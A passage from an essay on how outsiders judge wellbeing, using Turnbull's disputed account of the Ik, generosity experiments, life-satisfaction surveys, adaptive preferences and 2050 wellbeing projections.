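The village may look orderly because its people hide their troubles. Szegedin mentioned that it had no drug-treatment or juvenile delinquency programmes and did not burden the courts with criminal cases. That could mean such problems were rare, or that families took them to a rabbi or kept quiet because a scandal could spoil their children's chances of marrying. Critics of strictly Orthodox communities say families handle domestic violence and mental illness this way. Low crime figures cannot show which explanation is right, since they depend on victims going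 to the police.

Many residents declined to discuss even their finances with the reporter. They may have wanted only the ordinary privacy that most families in other towns would want. An observer would need to know the villagers well to tell privacy from concealment, and judging by Bethnal Green, she might still hear mainly what she hoped to hear.

Leaving can be hard. Vizel's brothers, though born in New York, spoke very little English before adulthood, and her father's English is still poor after some forty years of working with outsiders. Someone who leaves with that education also loses the network that helps people find jobs and lends them money. Parents may risk losing their children too: in 2008 *New York* magazine reported on a young woman who had left Kiryas Joel and was fighting to get her small daughter back from the community. This one case doesn't show how many others would leave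 if leaving were easier, but it is a reason for caution about the contentment of those who stay, some of which may be an adaptive preference.

Vizel, who left the community, is glad that her son is getting a secular education, and she reports that many people in the community blame their money troubles on their poor schooling. But she also thinks that outsiders underrate what the community offers in return, and points out that young Americans elsewhere often begin their working lives $40,000 in debt. She agrees, with qualifications, that the community is poor. A survey of the village today would leave out people who have moved away, including Vizel, and their reasons for going.

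## Can an outsider tell that a society lacks kindness?

The surveyors in Boston and the statisticians who counted incomes in Kiryas Joel never tried to measure affection, but the British anthropologist Colin Turnbull judged it directly. He did fieldwork among the Ik, in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, between 1964 and 1967, and decided that they had lost it. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he wrote that they were as "unfriendly, uncharitable, inhospitable and generally mean as any people can be".

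### What Turnbull reported

Turnbull had become known for *The Forest People*, about the Mbuti of the Congo, whom he described as singing, dancing and looking after one another. He went to Uganda to compare them with another hunting people, the Ik. He assumed the Ik would be kind too, because members of a small hunting band need each other to survive. Instead he found farmers close to starvation. The government had turned one of their main hunting grounds, the Kidepo Valley, into a game park, and then the rains failed.

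Colin Turnbull reported that people took food from the mouths of the old, laughed when children fell into the fire, and hid deaths in the family to avoid paying for a funeral. Mothers put their children out at three to find their own food. An excerpt in Washington State University's *Colin Turnbull's The Mountain People* describes Adupa, a starving girl whom he describes as mad. Other children beat her for her scraps, and her parents drove her away when she came home hungry. Eventually they let her in, shut the entrance behind them and left, and when they came back a week or more later she was dead.

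Turnbull argued that kindness is a luxury for times of plenty, and that the Ik had adapted to permanent scarcity by giving it up. He expected them to pass this selfishness on. He therefore proposed that the authorities round them up in "something approaching a military operation", split them into groups of about ten without regard to kinship, and settle them too far away to return. If he was wrong and Ik families did have close ties, his plan would have destroyed them.

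### Evidence against him in his own writing

Some of the best evidence against this verdict comes from Turnbull himself. In 1966 he published a chapter about the Ik in a collection on African tribal life. In that chapter, as quoted in a programme from the Belgrade theatre festival Bitef (1976), he called the Ik "a great family people" who helped each other "because they like to", and said planting was one of the happiest times of their year. He later wrote in a footnote that he believed both accounts were accurate, and that he might never have known this side of the Ik if he had arrived after the famine had truly set in.

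Turnbull was partly reconstructing an average year in the earlier chapter, so it isn't a simple record of better days. A contributor to the programme thought the Ik had simply fooled him in his first months. Still, the footnote is an admission that his impression of a whole people depended heavily on when he arrived.

What Turnbull saw also depended on where he looked. After her husband died, an elderly woman called Nangoli tore down their house in grief and walked across the border into Sudan. Turnbull followed and found her relatives living beside a stream in an open, inviting village, where people back from the hunt welcomed their visitors and shared their meat and berries. If selfishness had become part of Ik culture, these people should have brought it with them. The kinder families may have been the ones who left, but the simpler explanation is that the people in Sudan had enough to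 eat.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose mother was a friend of Turnbull's, noted in The New York Review of Books (2000) that Turnbull treated every kind person as an exception and claimed to know thoughts that nobody could have told him. Turnbull wrote that Adupa's parents put stones over her body only to stop hyenas from scattering pieces of her in a neighbour's field. The stones might equally have been the only burial two starving people could manage. What they did to her while she was alive is terrible on any interpretation, but Turnbull couldn't tell from the stones whether they grieved.

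### How the verdict spread

The anthropologist Margaret Mead praised *The Mountain People*, Colin Turnbull's book about the Ik of Uganda, on its dust jacket as the story of a people "who have become monstrous beyond belief". Peter Brook staged it in Paris in 1975, and Richard Dawkins used the "utter selfishness" of the Ik in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to show how much human cultures differ.

Some critics doubted Turnbull's account from the start. Time's reviewer, in *Misuse of Arcadia*, thought Turnbull was shouting from a moral pit he had dug himself. Vincent Crapanzano wrote that Turnbull had turned the Ik into figures in an allegory of modern man, and called the allegory the weakest part of the book. In 1974 the anthropologist Fredrik Barth accused him of letting hatred of the Ik distort his judgement. These objections reached far fewer people than the book and the play did.

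Joseph Tainter then used the Ik as an example in a theory of history. His *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). Tainter relied on Turnbull to present the Ik as a case in which even a simple society had collapsed. He mentioned drought, but as a permanent condition of life in a place where sharing brought "absolutely no advantage". He also wrote in the present tense, though the famine had ended two decades earlier.

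Someone quoted the description from Tainter's book in an online discussion of future societies, adding that famine might explain some of the behaviour and linking to criticism of Turnbull. The famine matters because most people in a subsistence future would, by definition, earn enough to keep going, while many Ik in 1966 did not have enough to stay alive. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about what could happen when a bad harvest pushes a subsistence society below that level than about whether people in a subsistence future would stop caring for one another.

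### Heine's objections

The linguist Bernd Heine spent February and March 1983 with the Ik and published an article about them two years later. He wrote that he sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people" from the one Turnbull had described. When he told the Ik what Turnbull's book said about them, they asked whether they could sue. Heine thought the problems with the book went well beyond the famine. At times more outsiders than Ik had lived at Pirre, where Turnbull did most of his research, and some of the people who told Turnbull about Ik customs were Didinga, another group. Turnbull also left out major features of Ik social life and, in Heine's view, projected his own feelings onto the people he studied.

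Heine also disputed Turnbull's explanation of what had gone wrong. Turnbull believed the Ik were hunters who had been forced to farm when they lost their land, but Heine found signs that farming had always been one of their main occupations. Schrock (2014), in *A grammar of Ik (Icé-tód)*, agrees that the Ik have both farmed and hunted for centuries at least. He also describes twelve clans whose members must marry outside their own clan, and calls kinship the backbone of Ik society. Tainter, however, had written that the clan names no longer had any structural significance.

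Heine stayed only two months and had gone mainly to study the language. But he visited soon after a cholera epidemic around 1980, which had killed hundreds of Ik and separated parents from children, and another famine in 1981. If these disasters had also ended kindness among the Ik, it had returned within about two years.

### A year among the "loveless people"

The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend went to live with the Ik in January 2016 for the Human Generosity Project, which studies how people in different societies help each other. According to Sapiens' *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, the team wanted a counterexample to the generous societies it had already studied. She stayed all year and returned in 2017 and 2018.

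*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) reports that households shared food, water, beer, clothes and money throughout the year. The Ik have a saying, *tomora maráŋ* ("it's good to share"), and their list of things to share includes companionship, love and mourning. Many believe that earth spirits bring trouble to people who refuse to share. Neighbours provided meals for an old man who lived alone. One community had permanently taken in a widow and her baby daughter from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik.

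Townsend was looking for selfishness, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain her findings than to explain Young and Willmott's picture of Bethnal Green. But she worked through an interpreter, and people may behave especially well in front of a guest, so the team also ran an experiment whose results they could compare with those from elsewhere.

### Twenty coins on a clipboard

In the *Dictator Game*, one player receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to another person. Townsend gave each of 120 Ik adults from 18 villages twenty coins worth 2,000 Ugandan shillings in total, which was about 50 US cents, or roughly a day's wage. The recipient would be another member of their community, and neither would learn who the other was.

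The researchers used four versions of the game, with 30 players in each. In the plain version, players heard only the basic rules. In another, they also heard that the recipient was in need, for example old and hungry. In a third, Townsend first asked players whether the earth spirits cause trouble for people who do not share and reward those who do. The last version combined the needy recipient with the questions about spirits.

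| Games | Average share given | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Ik, plain version | 23.3% | |
| 17 earlier studies with similar rules | 35.4% | 18.9–51.9% |
| Ik, all four versions | About 30% | |
| 445 earlier results, mostly from Western countries | 27.7% | 9.7–46.0% |

Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik are not unusual, since both Ik averages fall within the range expected from earlier studies. That is a fair reading, but the ranges are wide. In the plain version, the Ik gave about a third less than the average in comparable studies, and across all versions the most common gift was nothing. A people who matched Turnbull's description would presumably have given almost nothing on average, so the result counts against him, but it doesn't show whether the Ik are average or rather stingy.

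The game may also understate how generous the Ik are. They share food and shelter far more readily than cash, which they often lack when they need to pay for clinic treatment. The Ju/'hoansi, the !Kung of the Dobe area, gave relatively little in the same game even though they share constantly in daily life.

Only the version that mentioned both need and the spirits produced significantly larger gifts than the plain version. Mentioning either alone made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that the two ideas reinforce each other in Ik life. But the players divided the coins in front of Townsend, and some who had just answered questions about spirits that punish meanness may have guessed what she hoped to see. The samples were also small, and she recruited whoever was in the village when she visited.

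Turnbull's most serious charge was that the Ik didn't love their children or parents, and a gift of coins to a stranger can't show whether he was right. Even sharing food isn't always a sign of affection. One middle-aged man explained that if you keep your whole granary to yourself, you will still run out in the hungry season, and then nobody will help you. The old man's meals and the adopted widow are better evidence of kindness than the coins, but there are fewer such observations and they are harder to compare with other societies.

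### What starvation does to people

Townsend and colleagues reject the claim that the Ik have a culture of selfishness, but they accept that Turnbull's observations may have been accurate. The Ik still remember 1966 as a terrible year, and a neighbouring people call the famine the "year of one cup", after the government's ration of one cup of maize per person. Heine's criticisms give reason to doubt some of Turnbull's stories, but the later research can't show which stories are true. It does refute Turnbull's prediction that the Ik would remain selfish unless someone scattered them. They stayed together, and fifty years later sharing was an ordinary part of their lives.

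In *Does Scarcity Lead to Selfishness?* (Anthropology News, 2021), Townsend, Athena Aktipis and Lee Cronk explain how generous people can come to behave as Turnbull described. During the Second World War, researchers at the University of Minnesota kept 36 volunteers on very little food for six months. The men became quarrelsome and withdrawn, thought obsessively about food, and felt irrational hatred of others. They were conscientious objectors who had grown up in an ordinary American culture, so a culture of selfishness is unlikely to explain their behavior.

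Customs of mutual aid also stop working when everyone is in need at once. Suppose two households each need two sacks of grain to get through the dry season. In an ordinary year one harvests three sacks and the other one, and if the first gives away a sack, both survive. In a famine each harvests one. Neither has anything to spare, so no grain changes hands, however generous they are. An observer who visited only during the famine would see no grain shared in either a generous village or a selfish one.

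Like Holmberg among the Siriono, Turnbull mistook a catastrophe for a way of life. A longer stay during the same famine might not have corrected him. He needed to compare good years with bad ones, or Pirre with more villages like Nangoli's. Townsend's evidence has the opposite limitation, because she didn't see the Ik in a severe famine. They told her they share more in the hungry season, but they also accept that many people die in the worst famines and there is little anyone can do. Meinert, in *Vulnerability and Wisdom in Inter-generational Situations of Hunger among Ik in Uganda*, describes Ik elders as wise and powerful but extremely vulnerable to hunger. A visitor in a good year might see only the respect they receive.

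The famine also shows that material and non-material goods can't always be judged separately. Turnbull may have been right that the people around him in 1966 had lost much of the affection and help they once gave each other, but food would probably have done more to restore these than any attempt to change their values. The anthropologist Robert Dirks compared many famines and found that people may share more when food first runs short, then withdraw from one another as hunger becomes severe and prolonged. Greater wealth can also reduce sharing. As Maasai households in East Africa come to depend less on their herds, they exchange fewer gifts and put less effort into replacing animals that other families have lost. They may be losing companionship, or only insurance they no longer need.

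## Do people's own reports settle whether they are deprived?

Turnbull judged the Ik by what he saw them do, and Boston's surveyors judged the West End by its buildings. Both could have asked people to rate their own lives instead. Such ratings seem to remove the need to specify what wellbeing consists of, because each person applies their own idea of a good life and reports only the result. A researcher could then ask the same question in a hundred villages without knowing what a joke or a pig means in any of them.

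### Nineteen places with little money

In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues asked 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. All the communities, including Tuareg in Algeria, Tibetans in China and river people in the Brazilian Amazon, lived largely by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. The site averages ranged from 5.1 to 8.6, with a mean of 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, which McGill University's *Surprising new evidence on happiness and wealth* (2024) compares to the scores of wealthy Scandinavian countries in other polls.

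Only 64% of the households had received any cash during the study, so the researchers estimated income from possessions. At each site they chose ten kinds of items that people buy, such as machetes, phones or motorbikes, and added up what each household's items would cost new. They assumed that a year's income was equal to this total. On that estimate, 15 of the 19 sites had incomes below $1,000 per person.

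| Site | Average life satisfaction | Estimated income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | 8.6 | $560 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | 8.4 | $232 |
| Shangri-la county, China | 7.9 | $3,149 |
| Tsimane territory, Bolivia | 6.3 | $141 |
| Ordos Desert, China | 5.3 | $4,376 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 5.1 | $4 |

The five highest averages came from Latin America, and all six sites in sub-Saharan Africa averaged below 6. The scores alone can't show whether people in the Latin American villages live better or are more inclined to give high numbers.

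The researchers had picked the sites for a study of climate change, looking for places with few weather records and a variety of climates and livelihoods. They therefore had no reason to favour happy communities, but their sample wasn't representative of the world's poor. They avoided villages with large aid projects and, for convenience, those with 20 households or fewer. They drew households at random from a local census, then interviewed one or two household heads in each, meaning people with authority over how the family used its labour and resources. A daughter-in-law with no say in these decisions would not have been interviewed, and neither would anyone who had moved to the city.

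The comparison with richer countries is also indirect, because the surveys asked different questions. The *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries every year, uses ratings from the Gallup World Poll. In its 2022 edition, no country with a national income below $4,500 per person averaged above 5.5. At $1,000 per person, the trend line through Gallup's countries gives a rating of about 3.8, while the line through the 19 sites gives about 7.4. But Gallup doesn't ask how satisfied people are. The World Values Survey does, and its latest averages are about 1.0 point higher than Gallup's for the same countries. Earlier comparisons found a larger difference between the two questions where incomes were low. The wording could therefore account for well over a point of the 3.6-point gap, though probably not all of it.

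People can also have little money without being materially poor. Eric Galbraith writes in Scientific American's *Societies with Little Money Are Among the Happiest on Earth* that these communities "are not poor in the sense of lacking basic necessities". The original paper is more cautious, saying that some of them struggle to meet basic needs and stay healthy, which may explain the lower scores. It also cites a study of 33 similar communities, where cash from wages and business came to about $590 per adult a year, but total income was nearly $2,200 once researchers counted crops, livestock and forest products. The high scores are therefore good evidence that people can be satisfied with little cash, but weaker evidence that they would be satisfied with barely enough food, as in a subsistence future.

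The scores also don't show what makes these lives satisfying. Household wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35%, and wealth no longer made a significant difference once village was included. The researchers say they don't know what it was about the villages that mattered, but they suspect family, social support, spirituality and contact with nature. Asking people for reasons may not help much. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found that people often gave little explanation for their ratings, particularly when they were satisfied.

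Satisfaction ratings can only partly replace a specification of the non-material parts of wellbeing. If people in Guatemala say they are satisfied, we may not need to know why in order to believe them. But to predict whether people in a different society would be satisfied, we need to know which features of the Guatemalan villages made people there satisfied.

### What people think about on a ladder

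Gallup uses what psychologists call the Cantril Ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. In principle, people can decide for themselves what the best life contains, but the image may influence them, since people also talk about social ladders and climbing to the top.

*The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) tested this by randomly giving 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question. The first group saw the original. The second saw it without the ladder, and the third saw it without the ladder or the words "top" and "bottom". The fourth group rated how happy their lives were, and the fifth rated how harmonious their lives were. Afterwards, people described in their own words what the highest score meant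 to them.

When respondents answered the original question, 17.3% of their words were about power or money. This fell to about 11% when the ladder was removed, and to about 7% when "top" and "bottom" were removed as well. People who had seen the ladder wrote more about being rich, while those who hadn't wrote more about financial security, health and relationships. The wording about harmony produced the fewest words about power and money, about 5%.

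The researchers also asked people which level they would prefer. Fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder wanted to be at the top, and their average preference was 8.4, compared with 8.9 among people who were asked the same question without the ladder. This makes scores harder to interpret, because someone who puts herself on step 8 may be two steps short of her ideal or already at it.

Nilsson and colleagues studied only British people, and even with the original question, most of the words weren't about power or money. They also didn't test the satisfaction question that Galbraith's team used, which may have its own biases. Still, the experiment gives a plausible reason why rich countries do so well in the *World Happiness Report*. If the question makes people think about rank and wealth, it partly measures the material conditions it was meant to go beyond.

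Smaller changes may matter as well. At four of Galbraith's 19 sites, interviewers explained the question with examples of things that might make a life satisfying or unsatisfying, such as good or bad health or family problems. Those sites averaged 5.8, against 7.1 at the others. Mentioning illness just before asking for a rating may well lower it, but with so few sites the difference could also be chance, or life may have been harder at those four.

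### What interviews near Kilimanjaro added

For *What the World Happiness Report Doesn't See* (2022), Kaufman, Guest and colleagues went to the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, a country that the World Happiness Report regularly places near the bottom. Their Swahili-speaking team asked 200 adults the ladder question and had each person explain the number they chose. Two team members then read the explanations and judged whether each described a bad life (0 to 3), a mixed one (4 to 6) or a good one (7 to 10). People's own ratings fell in the range that matched this judgment in only 128 of the 200 cases.

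Some people didn't understand the question, and most had never heard one like it. One farmer switched between 0 and 10. Another answered 6 and then 8, believing her answer would help her financially. A third chose 10 because she hoped her children would one day own houses and support her.

Others understood the question but left out their troubles. A doctor chose 5 because she wanted to be in the middle, though she said her family was falling apart and that family mattered to her more than anything. A farmer chose 7 even though she could give her children only one meal a day, because her husband had married another woman and was providing for that woman instead. The farmer also couldn't pay the children's school fees or get treatment for the pain in her legs. A survey that recorded only her score would have counted her as doing well.

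Interviewees described pleasures as well as hardships. A 27-year-old farmer with tuberculosis rated her life 0. She had no house, she had left school because her mother couldn't pay, and her baby's father gave her no support. But when asked about the past week, she described seeing her child start to stand and her mother taking her side in an argument, and mentioned no negative feelings. Of the 22 women without professional jobs who rated their lives between 0 and 3, ten said their week had been more good than bad. People explained their ladder ratings mostly in terms of money and unstable families, but talked more about children, relatives and friends when describing their feelings.

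Neither answer is obviously right. Someone can have a good week and still have tuberculosis, or give a rating of 0 and still enjoy watching a baby stand. To combine the two answers, we would need to know how much each counts, and a specification should include those weights.

Kaufman and colleagues also needed something like a specification to find the mismatches, because their raters had to decide what a life rated 7 sounds like. The raters agreed with each other only moderately well. They knew the region and the language, so their judgement deserves respect, but they were still judging someone else's life. Anyone who corrects people's own ratings has to rely on some standard other than those ratings.

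### Healthier people who say life is worse

According to *When "health" is not enough* (Izquierdo, 2005), medical measurements showed that the physical health of the Matsigenka of the Peruvian Amazon had improved significantly over 20 to 30 years, but the Matsigenka said that their health and wellbeing had severely declined.

Part of the disagreement is about what "healthy" means. For the Matsigenka, it includes being happy, productive and good, as well as having a working body. A doctor who finds fewer diseases and a villager who says people are less healthy could therefore both be right. Izquierdo reports that the Matsigenka blamed the decline on sorcery and on stress caused by outsiders, including missionaries, teachers, health workers, officials and oil company employees. A summary of the research from CELF, a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, adds drinking, quarrels,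 and competition for scarce resources after people settled in permanent villages.

An outsider who doesn't believe in sorcery can still take this seriously, because accusations of sorcery are a sign that people fear and distrust their neighbours. The decline in trust may have been real even if the explanation was wrong. But people may also have remembered the past as better than it was. Older people would be comparing the present with a time when they were young and strong, and those who had died of the old diseases could not report their experience.

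Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking the same people every year. Godoy, Reyes-García and colleagues (2009), in *Moving beyond a Snapshot*, did this with about 700 adults in 13 villages of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Between 2002 and 2006, the value of the food they ate rose by about 6% a year after inflation, their weight for their height increased within the healthy range, and they reported anger much less often. But they also reported about 7% more illnesses each year. Until 2004, 75% said they had spent no days in bed through illness in the past two weeks, but by 2006 that share had fallen to 58%.

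Godoy and colleagues considered two reasons the reports might be misleading. As people grow richer, they may start to call things illnesses that they used to put up with. The researchers doubted this because the trend remained after they allowed for each person's wealth. People may also have learned that mentioning an illness could get them some of the medicine the team was giving out. In that case reports should have risen gradually, but they jumped in 2005 and 2006. The Tsimane may really have been ill more often, since being well fed doesn't prevent every disease.

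But over a longer follow-up, the share of Tsimane who called their health poor fell from 18% in 2002–2004 to 6% in 2009–2010, according to *Life*, a draft book chapter (Godoy, 2021). Rating one's health is different from listing ailments, because someone can list a cough and a sore back and still consider herself healthy. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about how people thought their health was changing.

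Over the same years, the Tsimane grew more satisfied with their food, while their social life seemed to be shrinking. The share who had received no visitors in the past month rose from 38% to 47%, and the share with no free time rose from 15% in 2006 to 23% by 2009–2010. Fewer people drank *chicha*, a home-brewed beer they usually share. Nobody asked them whether the better meals made up for having fewer visitors. Galbraith's team later recorded an average satisfaction of 6.3 among the Tsimane, but we can't tell from one later figure whether life had become better or worse.

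The Tsimane's answers also depended on whether researchers asked about joy or sorrow. Poor health made up about 30% of their reasons for being sad, but good health made up less than 5% of their reasons for being happy. Godoy thinks they took good health for granted, as Tolstoy's Pierre did with food. When asked what had made them happy that week, people answered "nothing" about 40% of the time. Godoy can't tell whether these people were miserable or already cheerful, or whether the interviewers were rushing. People also gave this answer more often as the surveys went on, perhaps because they had noticed that it shortened the interview.

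### Getting used to very little

People can fully understand a question and answer it honestly, and their answer may still be a poor guide to how well they live. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, takes its name from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and comes to believe he didn't want them. The fox's desires change without his noticing, because he can't get what he wants. Elster distinguishes this from the deliberate effort of a Stoic or a Buddhist to want less.

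Amartya Sen argued that poverty can teach people to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they can't have. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were generally worse off. Sen later pointed out that people in Kerala, which had the longest life expectancy in India, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, who died much younger. Kerala's people were better educated and used doctors more, so they were more likely to notice an illness and expect someone to treat it.

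Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it, because they had known nothing else. If asked to rate their lives, they might sincerely have given a decent score.

Robert Edgerton, an anthropologist, thought that whole societies could be in this position. His *Sick Societies* (1992), as Mathews and Izquierdo describe it, deals with peoples who failed to survive, kept harmful institutions or had customs that damaged their health. Edgerton wanted anthropologists to say which customs harm people instead of assuming that every long-standing custom serves a purpose. Elvin Hatch had made a similar argument in *Culture and Morality* (1983), reasoning that people in very different traditions recognise starvation and violence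 as such.

Edgerton and Hatch are persuasive about harms like malnutrition, which an outsider can measure without asking what it means to anyone. Their argument is much weaker for a lack of company, play or purpose. Turnbull was also certain he had found a sick society, and he was wrong about what the Ik would become.

### Do equal scores discredit the scale?

If people with very different lives give their lives the same score, we may suspect that the scale isn't measuring how well they live. A Guatemalan farmer and a Norwegian engineer may both say 8, though the engineer has far better health care. We would suspect this more strongly if foragers who lose half their children gave the same score as people who rarely lose a child.

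A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10 by where they fall between the worst and the best life they can imagine for themselves, and that we could measure all these lives on a common scale from 0 to 100. A villager's life is worth 40, and she can imagine lives from 10 to 50. She is 30 points up a range of 40, so she answers 7.5. An office worker's life is worth 70, and he can imagine lives from 10 to 90. He is 60 points up a range of 80, so he also answers 7.5. Then the villager gets a television and starts to imagine lives as good as 90. Her answer falls to about 3.8, though nothing else has changed.

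If people answer like this, equal scores don't show equal wellbeing, and falling scores don't show that life is getting worse. The model could describe the Matsigenka, who might have become less happy with their lives after learning how outsiders lived. But it assumes that the villager's life is worth 40 and the office worker's 70, which we have no way of measuring. If company and purpose count for a great deal, both lives might be worth 70, and the equal scores would be correct. Someone who rejects the scale because they think such different lives can't be equally good has already decided how much the material differences matter.

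The evidence also doesn't suggest that people simply adapt to everything. If they did, the averages at Galbraith's sites should have been similar, but they varied by 3.5 points. Richer sites also tended to report more satisfaction, about 0.9 points more for ten times the income. But other research has also found high scores in poor communities. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people generally reported high wellbeing, and the most traditional Maasai group was the most satisfied with life.

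Researchers could test how people use a rating scale by asking everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary lives. If Guatemalans gave every description a higher score than Norwegians did, we could adjust for the difference. This works well for things like difficulty in walking. It would be harder for companionship, because "she sees her sister every day" might describe a pleasure in one village and a burden in another.

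### Respecting people who have few options

Outsiders can easily use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. An outsider who treats villagers' complaints as evidence of deprivation, and their lack of complaints as evidence that they have adapted to it, can't discover that she is wrong. She should also ask whether her own preferences have adapted. People in rich countries who seldom see their friends may have stopped expecting to, so their contentment deserves the same suspicion.

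The philosopher Serene Khader takes adaptive preferences seriously but rejects the idea that people who have them can't think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader argues that what looks like a distorted desire is often a reasonable choice among bad options. For example, a woman may eat last and least because her husband's family expects it. She may know that she is hungry and care about her health, but also need the family's goodwill to protect herself and her children. Her choice then shows that her options are poor rather than that she doesn't value her own health.

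Khader counts a preference as a problem when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and is one we would expect to change in better ones. Even then, Khader wants aid workers to discuss it with the person, who may know about benefits and dangers that they have missed. If they persuaded the hungry woman to insist on an equal share, her husband's family might throw her out. Offering her a way to earn her own money could be safer, because it adds an option without taking away the ones she relies on.

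Deciding which preferences conflict with basic flourishing requires some idea of what flourishing is. Khader thinks a rough, minimal idea that people in many cultures could accept is enough for aid work. It probably is enough for hunger and violence, where almost everyone agrees, but it helps less in deciding whether someone who is content without friends has adapted to a loss or just prefers solitude.

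Khader's approach also depends on talking to people and offering them new options, so it can't help us judge a society that doesn't exist yet.

### Evidence that an outsider is right

In existing societies, an outsider who still thinks contented people are deprived can look for supporting evidence in how those people behave and what they say to each other. One sign is that people leave when they get the chance. Leaving is much harder than giving an interviewer a number, so it is less likely to reflect politeness or a misunderstanding. If all the young people in a village leave as soon as a road is built, we should doubt a high average score among those who stay.

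But people also leave good places, to earn money for their parents or to see a city. Others stay in bad ones because they would lose their family and livelihood if they left, as can happen in Kiryas Joel. One departure can also cause others. Suppose ten friends live in a village, and one leaves for a job. A second would have stayed if everyone had, but now leaves too. A third would have stayed after one departure but not after two, and so on until all ten have left. Nine of them would have preferred the whole group to stay, but an observer would count all ten as having rejected the village.

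Private complaints can also support the outsider's judgment. Someone who praises village life in front of the elders may tell a sister, or a trusted interviewer, that she hates it. The interviewers near Kilimanjaro met people in private, and the farmer who had rated her life 7 told them how little her children ate. If many people separately make the same complaint, and none of them expects to gain from it, an outsider has good reason to believe them.

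People complain everywhere, though, and a complaint about one thing doesn't show that someone is dissatisfied with their life as a whole. About 70% of the Tsimane said they had too little clothing, while 96% said they ate well or reasonably well. Some people exaggerate their troubles because they hope for help. Others stay silent because they are afraid or because, like the women Nussbaum met, they have never imagined an alternative. Private dissent is therefore least likely to appear where people have adapted most completely.

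The outsider's verdict is better supported if people who have lived both ways agree with it. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers. The Debden families had lived in both Bethnal Green and the new estate, and hardly any of those whose interviews survive wanted to go back. Their preference is better evidence than the opinion of a planner who had never lived in either place.

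But few people have lived both lives, and those who have may be unusual. They also lived them at different ages, so a man who hunted at 20 and worked in a town at 50 is comparing youth with middle age as well as hunting with wage work. Each life may also have changed what he enjoys. Older Matsigenka had lived both before and after permanent settlement. If their judgement decides the matter, settlement made their lives worse even though it improved their measured health.

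A new way of life also brings many changes at once, and people may want only some of them. In Godoy's survey, Tsimane parents expected their children to prefer Western health care as adults, but otherwise to want a largely traditional life, with *chicha* rather than bottled beer. The parents could be wrong, but an outsider who asked them only whether the old life or the new one was better would not have learned that they expected their children to want parts of both.

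## What do forecasts of future quality of life leave out?

The Tsimane parents could say which parts of their own life they expected their children to want. Forecasters cannot ask people in 2050 how they live, so they either extend trends from past surveys or use economic theory to work out how people will have to live.

### A projection to 2050

Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith (2019), in *Feasible future global scenarios for human life evaluations*, estimated how people around the world might answer Gallup's ladder question in 2050. They used six variables that together explain about three-quarters of the differences between countries in average ratings. Two are material: national income per person and healthy life expectancy. They call the other four non-material and take them from Gallup's interviews:

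- social support, the share of people with relatives or friends they can count on when in trouble;
- freedom, the share who are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives;
- corruption, the share who think it is widespread in government and business;
- giving, the share who gave money to charity in the past month, adjusted for national income.

When the researchers compared countries with each other, income was the strongest predictor of life ratings. But a forecast depends on what happens when a country changes, so they also compared each country's figures for 2005–2007 with those for 2014–2016. In this comparison, social support was a stronger predictor than income. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the countries' changes were spread) in social support went with a rise of 0.29 standard deviations in life ratings, compared with 0.19 for income.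 Healthy life expectancy was not a significant predictor.

To build their scenarios, they ranked countries by how fast each variable had changed. They then assumed that every country would change until 2050 at the rate found a tenth of the way from either the bottom or the top of that ranking. The world average in 2016 was 5.24.

| Scenario | Main yearly changes in every country | World average in 2050 |
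|---|---|---|
| Material, unfavourable | Income −0.3%, healthy life +0.12 years | 5.1 |
| Material, favourable | Income +4%, healthy life +0.55 years | About 5.9 |
| Non-material, unfavourable | Social support −0.8 points, freedom −0.8 points, corruption +1.0 point | 3.4 |
| Non-material, favourable | Social support +0.6 points, freedom +1.7 points, corruption −1.3 points | 6.9 |

An average of 6.9 would put the world near the 2016 level of Belgium and Costa Rica, while 3.4 would be below India's level that year. McGill University's *Global well-being in coming decades hinges on non-material factors* describes the range as running from a 35% drop to a 30% rise.

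The non-material range is probably too wide. A tenth of countries may lose social support quickly for nine years, but that doesn't mean every country could do so for more than three decades. If 80% of people in a country have someone to count on, a fall of 0.8 points a year would leave about 53% by 2050. Some of the fastest changes were also probably chance variation in survey averages, since only 21% of countries had a statistically significant trend in social support, compared with 76% for income. But the non-material range was still wider than the material one when Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith used less extreme rates. Recent history also supports them. Over the period they studied, average income rose by 17% and life expectancy by 2.6 years, yet the world's average life rating barely changed. By their account, falling social support offset the improvements in other variables.

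### Questions that nobody asked

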